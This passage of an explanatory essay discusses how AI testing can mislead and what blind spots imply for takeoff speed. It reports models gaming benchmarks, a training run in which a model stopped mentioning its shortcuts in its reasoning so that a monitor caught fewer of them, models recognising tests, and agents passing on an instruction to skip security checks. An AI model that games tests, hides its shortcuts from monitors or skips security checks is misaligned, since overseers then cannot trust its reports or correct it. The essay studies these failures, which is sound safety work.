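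The problem extends to tests of behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, meant to test whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### When a model judges itself

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers often use a language model as the judge. If the judge is a copy of the system under test, the two share many errors. For example, a model that has learned a false date will write it in an answer and then accept it when it grades that answer.

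Let $m$ be the share of the system's failures that the judge passes as correct. The judge then detects failures at a rate of only $p(1-m)$, so a test of $n$ cases with no detected failures gives

$$p < \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

If the judge misses 90% of the failures, a perfect score on 3,000 cases puts the failure rate below 1%, not 0.1%. People could reach the same bound by accurately checking 300 random answers and finding no failures. If the judge shares all of the system's errors, the test gives no bound, however many cases it contains.

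A tester can estimate $m$ by giving the judge answers that people have already identified as wrong. These should be the system's own mistakes, because the judge will probably catch mistakes from other sources more easily. Using a different model as the judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the system's, but models trained on similar data may share many errors.

Self-agreement can still give an early warning if something outside the model supplies the true answers for comparison, as Python did in the experiments where the data filter let some bad examples through.

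Part of Anthropic's August 2026 report assesses the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. That part includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Such a review could find gaps in the argument, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

### When training changes the evidence

Testers often read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A model that is about to cheat on a programming test, for example, may write its plan there. This evidence becomes less reliable if training penalises the model for what it writes in its reasoning.

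*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

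Over the course of training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who counted only the words related to cheating would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

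If the 26% is treated as a rise in the number of shortcuts, from 1,000 to 1,260, the model's reasoning mentions 888 of them at the start and about 801 at the end. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore detect about 10% fewer shortcuts, even though the number of unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google could detect the change only because it had the solutions as a second source of evidence. Developers should keep at least one source of evidence out of training and regularly check whether the others agree with it.

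According to a disclosure listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Anthropic's training also exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Testers may also lack the right measurement when a model comes out. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

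### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low". To support the new rating, Anthropic argued that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

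METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had proved reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

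It makes sense that the argument relied most on the capability claim, because that claim is the easiest to test. Testers can ask a model to carry out a harmful plan in a simulation and see whether it fails, although this assumes that the model tries its best. To show that a model would never misbehave, they would have to cover every situation that might trigger misbehaviour, which is much like proving that a chess model is sound. Anthropic acknowledges that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

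An argument from limited capability also gets weaker as models become more capable, even if their behaviour in tests stays the same. More then depends on the methods that METR found inadequate. In March, METR (2026) had already questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise tests.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reading only what a developer publishes can therefore give too favourable a picture.

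Giving reviewers more access only partly solves this problem for the public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

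### Choosing a test

The methods fail in different ways, so a developer can learn more by combining several than by scaling up one. The table includes the partner swaps from cooperative games and the exact checkers used in mathematics.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | With no failures in $n$ trials, a failure rate below about $3/n$ on similar cases | Cases that an opponent chooses, and conditions that differ from the test | Low per case, but a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many cases |
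| Deliberate tests of rare categories | A separate bound for each category | Categories nobody thought of | Expert time to find or write the cases |
| Swapping separately trained partners | Reliance on private conventions | Habits that all the training runs share | At least one extra training run |
| Attacker against a frozen system | That a blind spot exists, and how much effort it took to find | If the attack fails, anything a different attacker might find | No training for the chess attackers; often 5–26% of the victim's training compute in Go |
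| Exact checker | That each accepted output meets the formal requirement | Errors in the requirement, and problems the system never solves | Usually low per output, but many tasks have no such checker |
| The model as its own judge | Some careless or inconsistent answers | Errors that the judge shares | Very low, plus human checks to estimate what it misses |
| Reading the model's reasoning or internal activity | Some shortcuts and plans before they cause harm | Unmentioned shortcuts, and knowledge that doesn't affect behaviour | Fairly low, but developers must protect the reasoning from training pressure |
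| Outside review | Whether a developer's evidence supports its claims | Evidence the reviewers can't see, or can't show to readers | Expert time and access to confidential material |

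## What blind spots imply for the speed of AI progress

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it would last days, years or decades. Self-generated training matters to this dispute because it lets a system improve without waiting for people to supply examples. If the resulting ability is brittle, progress might be slower than test scores suggest, or just as fast but harder to control.

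### Two loops

A model that trains on its own games, text or answers creates a feedback loop through its training data. AI research creates another when AI systems write code, run experiments and propose changes for the next model, which then does the same work better. Fortune (2026) describes this as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build more capable successors with little human intervention. Many safety experts fear it could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

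Self-generated training and AI-run research can each happen without the other. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games, but people designed its successor. A company could let agents do all its research and still train the resulting model only on human text.

A model that trains on its own answers needs a reliable verifier, and a research agent needs a reliable way to tell whether a change improved the model. Judging a change is often harder than checking an answer, because a change can raise one score, lower another and have effects that nobody measures.

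### What people concluded from AlphaGo Zero

The best-known debate about takeoff began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years.

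Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured the view that AI progress will be fast. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson thought AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single project would get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better, with a simpler design than its predecessor. In about two years, computer Go went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing professionals, and this didn't require AI to do the research.

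Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But people had the same rules, and the program surpassed their centuries of learning after three days of self-play. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must therefore assume that the real world contains essential facts that AI can't learn quickly. Yudkowsky suggested writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

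Hanson replied that one narrow system is weak evidence about general ones. He agreed that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's, but doubted that a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple tool that beats people at a particular task, as sorting algorithms already did. He argued that most practical problems require complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design. He also estimated that at past rates of progress, broadly human-level AI might take centuries.

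Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later made a different case for gradual progress. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one year. He argued that before anyone builds a technology that transforms the world, someone can usually build a slightly worse version that is already useful, so AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. He still expects runaway growth eventually, and he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

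Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't. He also argued that the step from chimpanzees to humans brought language and technology quite suddenly by evolutionary standards. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should pick up easy improvements early instead of leaving them to accumulate.

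### What the Go attacks change

The attacks on KataGo don't undermine Yudkowsky's point about speed, since AlphaGo Zero overtook people in days and KataGo still beats them at ordinary Go. The attacks do weaken the idea that human Go knowledge had become worthless, because amateurs can recognise that a ring of stones is in danger when KataGo can't. But amateurs may work this out from the basic rule about liberties, in which case KataGo lacks good generalisation rather than centuries of accumulated knowledge.

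The repairs to KataGo give some support to Hanson's view that competence depends on many details. KataGo's developer had to add examples of particular attacks, and each repair left related weaknesses. However, Hanson's main argument was about breadth, and a flaw in a Go program is weak evidence about whether one system could do most jobs.

Language models are more relevant evidence on breadth. A fairly simple method, pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning, has produced ability in many fields, which makes Hanson's estimate of centuries look far too long. But that method starts from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge he emphasised.

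The attacks on KataGo weaken one reason to find gradual progress reassuring, which is that a slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems before more powerful ones arrive. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for three years of public use, so extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for faults. The attacks don't affect Christiano's forecast about economic growth.

### When gains feed on themselves

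A simple model helps to separate the positions. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds $g$ points of ability, and each later round adds a fraction $q$ of what the previous round added. After $n$ rounds, the total gain is

$$g + gq + gq^2 + \dots + gq^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is below 1, the total never exceeds $g/(1-q)$. With a first gain $g$ of 10 points and $q = 0.7$, the limit is about 33 points. If $q$ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

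| $q$ | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 96 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | None |
| 1.1 | 159 | 1,645 | None |

A loop with $q$ below 1 can still keep improving if it gets help from outside. Suppose fresh data, additional compute and human ideas contribute $b$ points every round, so that

$$\text{next gain} = q \times \text{last gain} + b$$

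The gain per round then settles at $b/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.7$ and $b = 3$, 3 points of outside help per round produce a steady gain of 10. Progress continues as long as the outside help does, but would stall without it. A stall in a closed self-play experiment, like the early plateau in R-Zero, therefore doesn't imply that a company with new data and more chips will stall too.

Verifier quality affects $q$, and it matters more as good ideas become rarer. Suppose AI agents propose 100 changes to a model, of which 30 would each add one point and 70 would each subtract half a point. A perfect verifier accepts only the good changes, for a gain of 30 points. A verifier that accepts 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones lets through 27 good and 14 bad, for a net gain of 20 points.

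Now suppose the easy ideas are gone and only 10 changes in 100 help. The perfect verifier still delivers 10 points. The noisy one accepts 9 good changes and 18 bad ones, so its net gain is zero. Progress with the noisy verifier has stopped while useful ideas remain, even though its error rates haven't changed.

The model measures progress in rounds but doesn't specify how long each round takes. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit within a year, so even a bounded gain could arrive very quickly. Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's example of a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one and does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such minds would probably not need the usual year and a half to develop the next generation of computer chips. But physical experiments and large training runs take time however fast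 the researchers think, so rounds can't keep getting shorter forever.

### The bet on learning without human data

David Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that the AlphaZero approach will work far beyond games. It believes that human data limits what a system can learn, so a system that relies on its own experience could go further. In the model's terms, the company hopes for a loop with a high $q$ and little need for human contributions.

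Outside games, mathematics and programming, the external signal would probably have to come from acting in the world, where a drug trial or a new business may take years to produce a result. How fast a system learns in these areas could depend more on how long results take than on how much practice it can generate.

Blind spots don't refute this bet. A system could discover excellent drugs even if it failed in rare situations, and laboratory tests would catch bad candidates before they reached patients. The bet looks weaker where the effects of a mistake appear slowly or are hard to trace back to it.

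### Two sceptical arguments

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. A runaway loop needs models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that grow from one generation to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three requirements, and that adding agents and compute increases loss and repetition.

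One source of friction is that agents can automate too narrow a range of research. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But much of a researcher's skill is in making many ideas work together without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance.

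Such damage may not show up in a single score, so the concern is about verification as well as ability. In the simple model, Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress fits a loop with $q$ below 1 and a steady supply of outside help.

Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because continued progress needs exponentially more resources. If we interpret the strength of the loop as $q$, then $q$ is about 0.1–0.2, and self-improvement would raise the pace that outside help can sustain by only about 11–25%.

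Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data. One argument in September 2026 was that there were no signs of acceleration, but new evidence from inside Anthropic challenged this less than two months later.

### What the labs' own data show

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their assessment in November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

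The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

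METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but they think other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

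Anthropic's redactions limit how much of METR's reasoning readers can check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises METR's finding that no bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for judging Lambert's and Naam's arguments.

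Another limit is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complicated work, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Tasks with clear answers are also where verifiers work best and self-generated training should be most effective. A doubling on such tasks could coexist with much slower progress on tasks that are hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

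Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each had contributed half, and compute kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

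Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same compute, discovering improvements two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

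The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

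METR's figures are not enough to determine whether $q$ is above 1. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. If the pace then stays at 2, AI is supplying 40% of all progress, which in the simple model means that $q$ is 0.4. This is higher than Naam's estimate suggests but still too low for the loop to sustain itself. If the pace keeps rising while outside help stays the same, $q$ could be much higher. Cotra's warning that superintelligence might be less than a year away depends on the acceleration compounding, which a single doubling does not establish.

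In November, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

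Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the high score for monitoring with the agents' weakness in core software engineering. The gap probably isn't entirely due to results being hard to check, because developers can test much of the serving code for speed and correct output. A 75% failure rate is too high to count as a blind spot in the sense used here, since anyone who tries the agents on such work will soon notice it.

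Both rows of the table show rapid growth, but completing tasks is only part of research. In September, OpenAI wrote in another report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. It also expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### Would blind spots slow research down?

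The argument that blind spots would slow AI progress needs two premises. The blind spots must affect essential research work, and people or other outside checks must be slow to make up for them. Suppose agents do half of a project ten times as fast as people, but people must still do the other half because the agents can't be trusted with it. The project then takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times, and even infinitely fast agents could only double the pace.

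There is good evidence that some such bottlenecks exist, including the low success rate on serving code and METR's finding about the most important parts of training. But most of these are ordinary weaknesses that developers can see and work on. A hidden blind spot doesn't necessarily slow a developer who doesn't know about it. KataGo, for example, kept getting stronger at ordinary Go for years while it remained vulnerable to rings.

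Repairing every blind spot before building the next model would take time. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took about 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Repairs slow progress only if a developer chooses to finish them before moving on, or if customers or regulators insist.

The opposite inference is that average ability is enough for research. This holds only if failures are roughly as rare in research as in testing, and someone catches the bad results before others build on them. The first condition is often reasonable, because research problems aren't selected to exploit a researcher's weaknesses. An agent that completes 46% of its tasks can save a lot of work if people or tests reliably identify its failures. If nobody can tell which tasks succeeded, a project that depends on five of them has about a 2% chance of being entirely right, assuming failures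 are independent.

However, automated research can end up searching for its own evaluator's mistakes, even if nobody intends this. The Go attackers searched for positions that KataGo misjudged, and a loop that tries thousands of changes and keeps whichever scores best is also searching for changes that its evaluator misjudges. Average-case ability is therefore enough only if the final check is much harder to fool than the agents' own judgement. Checks of formal proofs mostly meet that condition, but checks of a general claim that one model is better than another often don't.

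On current evidence, the second inference is stronger for the near future. METR found acceleration at a company whose models still have known weaknesses, so research can speed up before every weakness is fixed. Blind spots could matter more later, when people review a smaller share of the work and the remaining improvements are harder to verify.

### Faults that spread before anyone finds them

Blind spots could also make a fast takeoff more dangerous without affecting its speed. This is true only if faults pass from one generation to the next and finding them doesn't speed up as much as building new models does. Suppose a fault takes six months to discover. In that time it reaches one successor if the company builds a new model every six months, but six if it builds one every month. By then the later models may have written much of the code and many of the tests that the company relies on.

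Small experiments support the first premise. Hyperagents passed on an instruction to skip security checks, and models trained on another model's filtered output sometimes picked up its hidden preferences. Neither experiment involved a leading model building its successor, so they show that inheritance is possible but not how common it would be. A new model trained from scratch on different data might avoid some of its predecessor's faults, but research agents could still put the same mistake into its training code.

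The second premise is more uncertain, because AI can also speed up the search for faults. The program that found KataGo's ring weakness was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Fortune reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will bring a breakthrough in alignment, though many experts doubt that alignment work would keep up with other capabilities. Many safety questions also lack the clear signal of failure that the attackers had in Go.

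Little public evidence shows whether capabilities or safety work is accelerating faster. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would become much more important if those systems could fully build their own successors. In its October review, METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment.

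Thresholds that trigger extra precautions are meant to give warning, but they depend on the same measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.
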